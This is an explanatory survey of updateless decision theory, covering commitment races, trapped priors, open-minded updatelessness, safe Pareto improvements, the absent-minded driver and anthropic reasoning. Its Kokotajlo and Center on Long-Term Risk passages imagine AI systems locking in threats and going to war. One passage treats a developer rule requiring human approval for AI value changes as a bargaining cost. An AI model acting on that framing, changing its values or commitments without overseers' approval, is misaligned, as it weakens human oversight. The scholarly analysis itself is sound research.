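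UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, chooses one act at a time, so it can be uncertain about its other choices. But it can also fail to coordinate with itself, as the two numbered copies did. An agent that expected this would have a reason to rewrite itself to use UDT 1.1.

The simpler result for UDT 1.0 avoids this problem by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each act it prescribes also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

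In the more detailed result, the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 but does not know which acts that rule will select. Each self-modifying act can change only one response and can't force any further self-modification. By the fairness assumption, such an act is worth the same as its harmless counterpart would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. That can't be worth more than the best available pair of act and response. The agent expects its rule to choose the response from the best pair without being forced, so it gains nothing from the modification.

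This only just satisfies the Vingean Principle. The agent doesn't have to know what it will do, but it must rate its prospects at least as highly as it would if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradox without a consistent way of handling them. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as sketches. The results offer a solution for idealized agents under strong assumptions, but none of the theorems covers an agent that is still working out the mathematics.

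### Following better beliefs without abandoning the plan

A realistic agent would also need a way to avoid relying too heavily on the nearly arbitrary beliefs it started with. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands on the losing side, and the agent can receive $100 if it lands on the winning side.

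In one version, Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses. If the losing side now has probability *q*, a policy of paying is worthwhile when 100 × (1 − *q*) > 10 × *q*, or *q* < 10/11. Nine losing tosses out of nine would bring *q* to exactly 10/11, and after ten out of ten the agent should refuse. In the other version, the chance of the prize depends on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice results it might have seen, so the agent should pay regardless of how the practice tosses landed.

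An updateless agent acts on evidence only when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way. Such an agent would act on its latest mathematical beliefs unless it had a good reason not to, so its poor early beliefs would do less harm.

Nobody has yet worked out how to guarantee this. One obstacle is that an agent can learn by thinking, even when it observes nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore replace the observation with the agent's complete list of beliefs, so that a policy assigns an act to each possible list. But at any time, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only a finite number of statements, and a statement describing the whole list is much longer than any of them. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat deals with this problem by adding probabilities for these long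 statements so that each change in the inductor's beliefs counts as an ordinary update. The agent still needs sensible expectations about what would follow from choosing a given act in a given state of belief, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that some further conditions would provide them.

In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski describes *Communication & Trust*, a 2025 follow-up paper, as an incremental improvement. He has since put less emphasis on combining UDT with learning, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS. He now studies when one logical inductor should trust another if both update, with one representing human scientific progress and the other representing AI.

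## Choosing a prior when other agents respond

An updateless agent judges every plan by the same prior, so a bad prior leads it to bad plans. If the prior is wrong about a coin, the agent loses some money. It can do much worse if the prior is wrong about other agents, because their plans may depend on what they expect it to do. The agent or its builder has to decide which beliefs the agent will keep and how much later information it will ignore.

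### Two drivers with the same prior

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The table gives the payoff to the first driver and then to the second.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival swerves. Going straight is worth 4*q*, and swerving is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. So going straight is better when *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.9, it is worth 3.6 and swerving is worth 2.8.

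Suppose both drivers start with *q* = 0.9 and never revise it. Both go straight, and each gets 0 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had swerved. Neither miscalculated, but each had assigned only a 10% chance to the other going straight. If the drivers knew that they reasoned identically, they could treat their choices as linked, as the psychological twins did, and both swerve, but most rivals don't know this about each other.

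If the rival's choice doesn't depend on the driver's policy, a driver who watches the rival and does the opposite can expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, slightly more than by always going straight. An updateless driver can adopt this policy too. But the results are very different if the rival can predict the policy and choose the best reply to it.

| Driver's policy | Rival's best reply | Driver's payoff |
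|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | Swerve | 4 |
| Do the same as the rival | Swerve | 3 |
| Do the opposite of the rival | Go straight | 1 |
| Always swerve | Go straight | 1 |

Watching the rival was worth an extra 0.1 when the rival's choice was fixed. Against a rival who responds, it costs the driver 3.

The driver may not know which kind of rival it faces. Let *s* be the prior probability that the rival will go straight no matter what, and suppose that any other rival will choose the best reply. Always going straight is worth 4 × (1 − *s*), while doing the opposite of the rival is worth 1 against either kind. The driver should therefore always go straight if *s* is below 3/4. But a rival who reaches the same answer by the same reasoning will also go straight no matter what, so a low *s* becomes less accurate as more drivers rely on it.

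### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what can happen when several agents see an advantage in committing first. In a game of chicken, if one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best by swerving. Each therefore has a reason to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at once, they crash. The argument concerns agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves.

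Being first in this sense means settling on a policy before learning about the other agent's, and has little to do with clock time. An agent can learn about a rival's policy just by working out what the rival is likely to do. If it concludes that the rival is committed to going straight, it will do best by swerving, and a rival who foresees this has good reason to commit. So an agent can have a motive to commit before it has thought very much. Going updateless is like making many commitments at once, as Kokotajlo points out, so agents also have a motive to do it early, with whatever prior they happen to have.

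Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents would weigh the benefits of further thought against those of committing early, and would commit sooner than is good for them as a group. They might therefore fail to foresee the crash in time to make a better commitment. He imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and years later they meet and go to war.

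These standards can conflict. In a simple example, two agents have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree, and the first has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, here two thirds, so the first gets $33.33 and the second gets $66.67. If each insists on the standard that favours it, believing that it is standing up to a bully, they demand $116.67 in total and get nothing.

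Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) traces the problem to UDT. An updateless agent does well against agents who update, because it can bully them or refuse to be bullied. But when two updateless agents meet, each tries to predict how the other will respond to its policy, and to choose that policy first. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an act, and the race leaves less time to do it.

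The agents may also have no shared prior. Someone who pays Omega after tails is coordinating with the self who would have seen heads, and this works because the two share a prior. Two separate agents who set aside everything they have learned have no reason to end up with the same one. People's beliefs mostly agree because they have lived in the same world for a long time, but an updateless agent leaves out that kind of experience when choosing its policy. In Chicken, it is stable for either driver to go straight while the other swerves, but drivers who each formed a prior alone have no basis for expecting one of these outcomes over the other. In most accounts of how players settle on one outcome, they learn by repeating the game, in reality or in imagination. Demski's post argues that this requires some form of updating, and that even repeated play can settle on outcomes that are bad for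 everyone.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness about mathematical facts, argues that UDT does not solve most problems of this kind.

1. An agent can fit its act to the situation better if the act depends on what it learns.
2. But this dependence gives other agents some control over the act, if they can predict it or affect what the agent learns.
3. So for each piece of information, the agent has to decide whether its act should depend on it, and must do so using beliefs that don't yet take the information into account.
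4. These beliefs may be wrong, and different agents will have different ones.

An agent can therefore end up with a *trapped prior*. Suppose a driver starts by believing that almost every rival will give way to a firm driver and exploit a flexible one. The best policy under this prior is to go straight no matter how earlier rivals behaved. After a string of crashes, the driver may well conclude that most rivals don't give way. But it still judges its policy by the prior, so it keeps going straight.

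Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the same problem arises in that decision. If the selection procedure depends on all the information, other agents can still influence the result. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless again. The agent could avoid the problem if it knew exactly where a fact would be useful. For example, if it needed a fact only to answer a television quiz question, it could plan to use the fact there and ignore it everywhere else, but it usually won't know this in advance.

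Soto compares a firm updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on one estimate of the odds. In Chicken, a driver who always goes straight gets a payoff of 4 or 0, while one who waits and does the opposite of the rival never gets less than 1. Gamblers who risk only a limited part of their wealth on each bet tend to last longer than those who maximize their expected wealth, so agents who update might also last longer. But Soto grants that agents who update might lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, and he doesn't claim to know which kind of agent would survive.

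Soto agrees that UDT maximizes prior value, and none of this shows otherwise. But he argues that prior value can be a poor guide when the prior leaves out much of what matters, which is likely when it has to cover other agents as complicated as oneself.

### Whether information can hurt

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that an updateless agent might be afraid to learn things. He sees learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted. On this view, an agent never needs to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent would accept a loss to punish it for knowing something. For example, an updateless driver in a game of Chicken can study its rival for as long as it likes and still go straight.

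Soto agreed and said he had already allowed for this. His updateless agents let their acts depend on information when their priors favour it, and he had called them "scared" of information only to make the idea vivid. But I think he is right that their priors still determine which information they respond to, and that agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Seeing the other car doesn't help a driver whose policy is to go straight whatever it sees, and whether that policy is good depends on how many rivals will swerve.

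Yudkowsky has also suggested how to treat a rival who commits first. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. One demands $6, and the other thinks $5 each is fair. The second should agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the first expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more. With this policy the second gets about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 from always agreeing.

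The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose a driver goes straight with probability *r* when its rival has already committed to going straight. The rival's expected payoff is then 4 × (1 − *r*). When *r* is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 the rival would get if both swerved, so bullying is unprofitable. With *r* just above 1/4, the driver expects about 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get by swerving.

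This works as a deterrent only if the rival takes it into account. A rival who committed early, expecting everyone to give way, will go straight regardless, and the two will crash about a quarter of the time. Even an intelligent rival could do this, because the commitment may have looked excellent under its prior. Agents who each want only a fair share can also fail to reach a deal if they disagree about what is fair. In the example with $100, the second agent asks for $66.67 because it accepts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The first thinks $50 would be fair and agrees with a probability just under 3/4, so they fail to reach a deal more than a quarter of the time.

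Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties he thought a solution should have, and didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either.

Some commenters on Soto's argument proposed designing agents that no information can harm. An agent that learns something can still do what it would have done without knowing it, so in principle the knowledge need never leave it worse off. If an agent finds that it would accept a loss to avoid learning a fact, that is a sign that it would misuse the fact, and it should correct that part of its policy. The agents should also make it worthwhile for others to think about them, by first trying to agree on a joint plan and then limiting what a rival can gain by refusing.

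Soto answered that an agent with this property would gain nothing from being able to make commitments, and he thinks only a completely updateless agent can achieve that. Such an agent would never regret learning anything, as judged by its prior, but that prior could still be terrible. The proposal is more promising if the designers know roughly what sort of rivals the agent will meet. Soto accepts that many kinds of thinking may be safe in practice, but denies that any rule will be safe under every prior.

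### Ignoring some things and using others

An agent can also be *partially updateless*, updating on some information and ignoring the rest when it chooses its policy. Such agents don't fall on a single scale, because two of them may ignore different facts without either ignoring more than the other. One suggestion is to update on the results of one's own calculations but not on observations of the world. The agent would still pay Omega after a coin toss, and it would have no reason to avoid thinking by committing early. It would refuse to pay if the game used a digit of pi instead of a coin, but supporters accept this because they think such games are rare. Soto doubts that every agent would choose to ignore the same information. An agent that expects others to exploit its willingness to think may still prefer to commit early.

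Another approach is to let the agent replace its prior when it finds that the prior left something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have never thought of some relevant possibility, rather than giving it a low probability. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan after it discovers such a possibility. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows whichever still-available policy is best under that prior.

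In one version of Chicken, a driver gets 0 for going straight if the rival swerves, −1 for giving way to a rival who goes straight, and −10 in a crash. An ordinary rival predicts the driver's policy perfectly and does the opposite, while a "crazy" rival always goes straight. If the driver's prior gives the crazy type probability *c*, going straight has an expected value of −10*c*. Giving way is worth −1, because both types of rival then go straight. The driver should therefore give way if *c* is above 1/10.

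Now suppose the driver has never thought of crazy rivals. It plans to go straight, confident that any rival will predict this and swerve. Then it sees the rival go straight and realizes that a rival could be crazy. If it decides that it should have given the two types equal probability, going straight has a prior value of −5, so an open-minded driver swerves.

An ordinary rival can exploit this by going straight to make the driver think of crazy rivals and give way. The driver then gets −1 against a rival it would have beaten by staying closed-minded. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid this sort of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded policy. A driver who refuses to be exploited will crash into every rival who really is crazy, and by its own revised beliefs it loses more from those crashes than it would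 from being exploited.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes a similar case for revising the prior, using a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for money after tails and the agent pays. A week later Omega repeats the request, based on the same toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so the agent pays again. After a year at $100 a week, the agent has paid $5,200 on a coin that it has known all along landed tails. In a comment on Demski's piece, one of the developers of open-minded updatelessness explains that they meant the prior to change through awareness of new possibilities and through reflection on how one ought to set priors. Seeing the same coin again doesn't automatically lead to either change, so getting the agent to stop paying requires a further argument.

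Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, points out that choosing what to forget is itself a decision. Pure UDT leaves no such choice, because the agent picks its policy from maximal ignorance. But an agent that ignores too much can't compute a good policy, or may no longer be able to say what it wants, so in practice it has to keep some knowledge. Nesov describes this as choosing which more ignorant agent to follow. The choice has to be based on what sort of agent that is, without first looking at what that agent would decide, since otherwise the chooser would just be picking the decision it already preferred.

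On this view, the more ignorant agent could be built from knowledge that two rivals share, or from a moral principle they both accept, instead of being an earlier self. Each rival could treat this agent as an adviser and follow the policy it recommends. Two drivers who followed the same adviser could both swerve. This would provide the shared starting point that Demski finds missing, but the drivers would first have to agree on an adviser, and each might prefer one that favours their own side.

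### Making a clash less costly

Recent work on bargaining between AI systems aims to reduce the harm from incompatible commitments without first settling which prior or standard of fairness is right. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering the conflict. The agenda treats a decision to follow UDT from now on as a commitment of this kind.

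They could instead promise to withdraw the demand if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. But an AI may expect its rival to exploit this by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional demand. It faces the same trade-off as the driver deciding whether to watch their rival.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The usual approach is to make conflict less destructive while everyone still bargains as though it were as bad as before. In Chicken, suppose the drivers install barriers that raise the payoff of a crash from 0 to 0.5 each. If they choose exactly as they would have without the barriers, the two who crashed at *q* = 0.9 each get 0.5 instead of 0, and every other outcome stays the same.

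However, safer crashes might encourage drivers to go straight. With the barriers, going straight is worth 4*q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 1 + 2*q* whenever *q* is above 1/3. Without them, *q* had to be above 1/2. A driver who thinks the rival has a 40% chance of swerving would therefore swerve without the barriers and go straight with them. A rival who anticipates this may refuse to install the barriers. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying what would assure each side that the other won't raise its demands.

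According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that each agent would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs and what they can verify. Their version leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands, so in Chicken, two drivers who both went straight would each get a payoff of at least 1. The Center hopes to relax some of the assumptions. It expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an earlier commitment could rule them out. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt a harmless substitute target for threats when no human could be reached.

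## Recovering the best plan without changing the payoffs

An updateless agent can get stuck with a bad prior, so it would be useful to have an agent that keeps updating, chooses one act at a time and still follows the policy with the highest prior value. Ann manages this in her bet on the coin because what she does after heads doesn't affect what happens after tails. An agent can also manage it in some problems where its choices affect one another, provided it has suitable beliefs about which of several identical-looking situations it is in.

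### The absent-minded driver

A driver is going home along a road with two intersections. If she turns off at the first, she gets 0. If she turns off at the second, she reaches home and gets 4. If she drives past both, she gets 1. The intersections look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the case in 1997.

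Because she observes the same thing at both intersections, her policy is a single number, the probability *p* that she continues. Its prior value is

0 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always turning off is worth 0, so her best policy is to randomize. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, mixing never beat the better pure policy.

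Suppose she adopts *p* = 2/3, follows CDT, and arrives at an intersection. She considers changing only her present choice and assumes that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. To compare her options, she needs a probability that she is at the first intersection. Over many trips, she reaches the first intersection every time and the second on two thirds of trips. If she weights each intersection by how often she visits it, the first has probability 3/5 and the second 2/5.

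| | At the first (3/5) | At the second (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two acts are worth the same, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. If *p* were lower, continuing would look better, and if it were higher, turning off would. So 2/3 is the only policy she would be content to follow. (The 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because a trip on which she passes the first intersection includes two arrivals and counts twice.)

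She needs these particular weights. If she assigned each intersection a probability of 1/2 regardless of her policy, the two acts would have equal expected value at *p* = 1/3, which has a prior value of only 1.

It also matters what she takes her choice to control. Suppose she keeps the weights of 3/5 and 2/5 but assumes that whatever probability *q* she now adopts, she will also use at any later intersection. She then values *q* at

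3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*),

which is greatest at *q* = 1/3. She would therefore abandon the plan of 2/3 as soon as she reached an intersection. Battigalli (1997) summarizes the lesson that Piccione and Rubinstein drew, which is that the best plan made in advance may not be time consistent even though the agent's preferences over outcomes never change.

### Why the visit weights work

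The driver agrees with her plan because the effect of a small change in policy equals the sum of its effects on single choices, each weighted by how often she expects to face that choice. If she raises *p* slightly, the prior value 4*p* − 3*p*² changes at a rate of 4 − 6*p*. Continuing beats turning off by 4 − 3*p* at the first intersection and loses to it by 3 at the second. She always reaches the first and reaches the second with probability *p*, so the weighted sum is (4 − 3*p*) − 3*p*, which is also 4 − 6*p*.

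Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* for any finite problem where the agent's act can depend only on its present observation. Suppose the agent makes some act slightly more likely after a given observation. Prior value then changes at a rate equal to the number of times the agent expects to make that observation, multiplied by the act's expected value under CDT with visit weights.

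If a policy has the highest possible prior value, CDT can't rank any of its acts below an alternative, because shifting a little probability to that alternative would then raise the prior value above its maximum. So in these memoryless problems, an agent who follows CDT with visit weights has no reason to deviate from any policy that UDT could recommend.

### Two rules for belief about one's place

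Weighting situations by how often they occur applies the *self-indication assumption*. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines this assumption as reasoning as if one were picked at random from all the observers one might be. Under the rival *self-sampling assumption*, an agent gives each possible world its ordinary probability and then, within each world, reasons as if it were picked at random from the observers in some reference class.

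The two rules conflict in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Under self-indication, the three possible wakings are equally likely, so on waking she gives heads a probability of 1/3. Under self-sampling, she keeps the probability at 1/2 because she expected to wake whichever way the coin landed.

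The results for EDT use a version of self-sampling with the smallest possible reference class. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes it as updating only by ruling out worlds in which nobody makes the observation one has made. An EDT agent with this rule treats its choice as settling what it does every time it makes the same observation. It discards the histories in which that observation never occurs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In a memoryless problem this doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, as in Dai's urn example, because its response can't affect the discarded histories or their probabilities. The agent therefore picks the response with the highest prior value, given its responses to other observations. The driver sees an intersection on every trip, so she maximizes 4*p* − 3*p*² and again gets *p* = 2/3.

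A policy is *stable* for an agent if the agent never prefers to depart from it while following it. Every policy with the highest prior value is stable under EDT with self-sampling, and every policy stable under EDT with self-sampling is also stable under CDT with self-indication. Tewolde and colleagues credit this ordering to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, following Piccione and Rubinstein.

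### Counting the same copy twice

A simple bet shows that each decision theory must be paired with its own rule about beliefs. A machine tosses a fair coin and makes one copy of an agent after heads and two after tails. The copies can't tell how the coin landed. Each copy may accept a bet that loses *y* dollars after heads and wins *x* dollars after tails, and all want to maximize the copies' combined winnings.

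A policy of accepting has a prior value of ½ × 2*x* − ½ × *y*, so the copies should accept if 2*x* is greater than *y*. The table shows when an agent that updates would accept.

| | Self-indication (tails has probability 2/3) | Self-sampling (tails has probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT (counts one copy's winnings) | 2*x* > *y* | *x* > *y* |
| EDT (counts both copies' winnings) | 4*x* > *y* | 2*x* > *y* |

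An agent that combines EDT with self-indication counts the extra copy twice. It considers tails more likely because tails would mean two copies, and then it adds up both copies' winnings. An agent that combines CDT with self-sampling doesn't count the extra copy at all.

The correct threshold depends on what the copies care about. If they want the highest average winnings per copy, accepting is worth ½ × *x* − ½ × *y*, so they should accept only if *x* is greater than *y*. CDT with self-indication still gives the right answer, because one copy's bet now adds only *x*/2 to the average after tails. Armstrong argues that bets therefore cannot be used to settle which rule about beliefs is correct. He prefers to derive the decision from the coin's ordinary probabilities and the agent's values, and describes the result as a version of UDT for problems about copies and lost memories.

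An opponent can exploit the double counting. The philosopher Rachael Briggs constructed a pair of bets for Sleeping Beauty that *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out in general form. For example, suppose Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 after heads and loses $14 after tails. On each waking, she can take a second bet that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. The Sunday bet is favourable at even odds, so she accepts it. On waking, an EDT agent with self-indication also accepts the second bet, because the double counting makes her weigh 4 × $6 against $19. After heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and after tails she loses $14 and wins $6 twice, so she ends up $2 poorer either way.

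*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't commit, she wakes up thinking tails more likely, and her later decision isn't shown to be a mistake just because the two decisions together lose money. The paper also objects to choosing beliefs about a coin to fit one's decision theory or how much one cares about other copies. This is a reasonable defence of her beliefs, but it does not help an agent who updates to recover the best policy made in advance. It amounts to saying that such an agent need not follow that policy, which is the position of someone who refuses to pay Omega.

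Double counting can occur without amnesia. In an example from Paul Christiano, an agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true and consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator outputs "true." A vast universe contains *N* copies of the agent in this position, each with its own calculator, and the agent cares about their total winnings. The agent can bet on the statement, winning $1 if the statement is true and losing $1,000 if it is false.

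An EDT agent who has updated to 99% reasons that if the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies saw the same answer and will win, and if it is false, only 0.01*N* copies saw that answer and will lose. It values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × 1,000 = $0.88*N*.

With the prior probability of 0.5, the same sum gives a loss of about $4.5*N*. The agent has used the calculator's reliability once to form its belief and again to count the copies. Under self-sampling with the smallest reference class, the agent would not update, because the universe is so large that some copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true. It would then refuse the bet, as it should.

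### Stable policies that are not the best

Every policy with the highest prior value is stable, but many stable policies are worse. Suppose an agent will make two observations, in different rooms, and will forget the first before making the second. In each room it chooses A or B. It gets 5 if it chooses A both times, 10 if it chooses B both times, and nothing otherwise.

If the agent's policy is to choose A in both rooms, switching to B in one room would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0. In each room it expects to choose A in the other, so it has no reason to switch. The policy is stable, even though choosing B in both rooms would double the payoff. Choosing A with probability 2/3 in each room is also stable, because A and B then have the same expected payoff of 10/3, but this is worse than always choosing A or always choosing B. A search over complete policies directly finds the best one, which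 is to choose B in both rooms.

An EDT agent would escape if the rooms looked identical, because it would expect to make the same choice in both. A CDT agent could still be stuck at 5, because it considers changing only one choice at a time. Tewolde and colleagues give a small game in which one CDT-stable policy is worth 0, one EDT-stable policy is worth 1, and the best policy is worth 5/4. The visit weights can't prevent this, because they correctly measure the effect of a change only when it is small. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that the CDT value of a new act is a first-order approximation and can be unreasonable when the new act is far from the old policy.

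Because the situations in the two rooms are so similar, an EDT agent could treat its choice in one as evidence about its choice in the other, and it would then get the 10. But Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, shows that agents who reason this way can be led into a sure loss under either rule about beliefs. The loss arises when an act is evidence about what the agent would do with different but symmetric information.

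*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has an example with a coin that is equally likely to land on heads, tails or its edge. The agent wakes in the first of two distinguishable situations after heads, in the second after tails, and in each of them in turn after an edge landing. Choosing Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and choosing Right pays 2 per waking after an edge landing. Before the toss, always choosing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 and always choosing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. But an agent that wakes in the first situation rules out tails and gives heads and edge even odds. Left is now worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. If the agent expects to choose the same way in the symmetric second situation, Right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, so it chooses Right. It has updated on being in the first situation while also counting the payoff from its choice in the second.

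Stable policies still have a practical use, because they are much easier to find than the best policy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several algorithms on 61 problems involving forgetful agents, including agents that can't tell a simulated test from the real world. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy failed to finish on all but tiny problems. Gradient descent, which improves a policy by small steps until no small step helps, handled much larger ones. Regret matching was faster still, often by orders of magnitude, and its policies were at least as good as gradient descent's and sometimes better. It gives each act a probability in proportion to how much more the agent would have earned from it so far, ignoring acts that would have earned less.

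None of these faster methods is certain to find the best policy. The same paper includes a version of the driver's road with three intersections, where turning off at the third pays 10, passing all three pays 1, and turning off earlier pays nothing. A driver who always turns off gets 0. Her policy is stable because continuing once would not help, as she would turn off at the next intersection. Yet continuing with probability 20/27 at each intersection has an expected payoff of about 1.83.

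Still, a stable policy always exists. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this result to games with several forgetful players.

### When a predictor responds to the policy

These equivalences assume that the agent's response to an observation matters only in histories where the agent makes that observation. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption. If the agent pays after tails with probability *r*, and Omega pays out after heads with the same probability, the prior value is 4,950*r*, which has a slope of 4,950 in *r*. CDT with visit weights gives a slope of −50, because the agent sees tails half the time and loses $100 each time it pays. It leaves out the 5,000 contributed by a one-half chance of $10,000 in the heads branch, where Omega acts on a forecast and the agent makes no choice. EDT with self-sampling also leaves out the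 5,000, because the agent discards the heads branch when it sees tails.

The equivalence holds again if Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent and showing the copy tails. An agent that sees tails is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the copy after heads. If the copy also cares about the money the real agent receives, the expected value of paying under CDT is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, so the agent pays.

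Cooper and colleagues apply this idea to the version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. They imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, filling the opaque box at random after heads and simulating the agent and copying its choice after tails. Under self-indication, the agent has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. If it is, one-boxing gains the real agent $1,000,000. Otherwise, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing therefore has an expected value $332,667 higher than two-boxing, so an agent following CDT takes one box. The agent faces the choice 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, which is the difference between the prior expected values of one-boxing ($750,000) and two-boxing ($251,000).

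They then ask whether simulations can stand in for every kind of dependence on a policy. In one of their cases, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose on two separate wakings, with no memory of the first on the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

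1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This formula describes someone who runs three simulations of Dorothea, takes the majority choice with probability 5/6, and does the opposite otherwise. With two wakings there are six simulations, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which has a value of about 2.19. This policy is stable under CDT with these beliefs. But always defecting is also stable, with a value of about 2.08, so she still might not reach the best policy.

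Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists when the dependence is a suitable polynomial. If the dependence is only continuous, simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can also assign beliefs directly, without a model of simulations, so that CDT endorses every policy with the highest prior value.

None of these methods covers a predictor that reacts to a threshold. Suppose Omega pays after heads only if the agent's probability of paying after tails is at least 0.9. The best policy is to pay with probability exactly 0.9, because that is the lowest probability that wins the prize and a higher one gains nothing more. Omega's payment jumps at 0.9, and no finite number of simulated choices can reproduce that jump, since their average result changes smoothly with the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues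 show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about one's location will always make CDT compatible with the best policy.

Even where the mathematics works, an agent needs a reason to believe that it might be a simulation. A predictor could study the agent's past behaviour or DNA without running anything that resembles it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, whether or not it is a copy. Someone who accepts this can keep CDT and still take one box, but it is a large assumption about what the agent is, and people who reject one-boxing have little reason to accept it.

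### Learning from rewards

An agent might also learn a policy by trial and error, without any theory about where it is. In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each act in each situation, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries others.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such learners behave when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In its example, if a self-driving car tests cautious driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell and treat it normally. But once people know that a type of car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it, so caution works less well as a policy than it did in the test.

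A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner eventually stops taking acts that look inferior, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other policy, its estimates would eventually show that another act had a higher expected reward than one it was taking, and it would change its policy.

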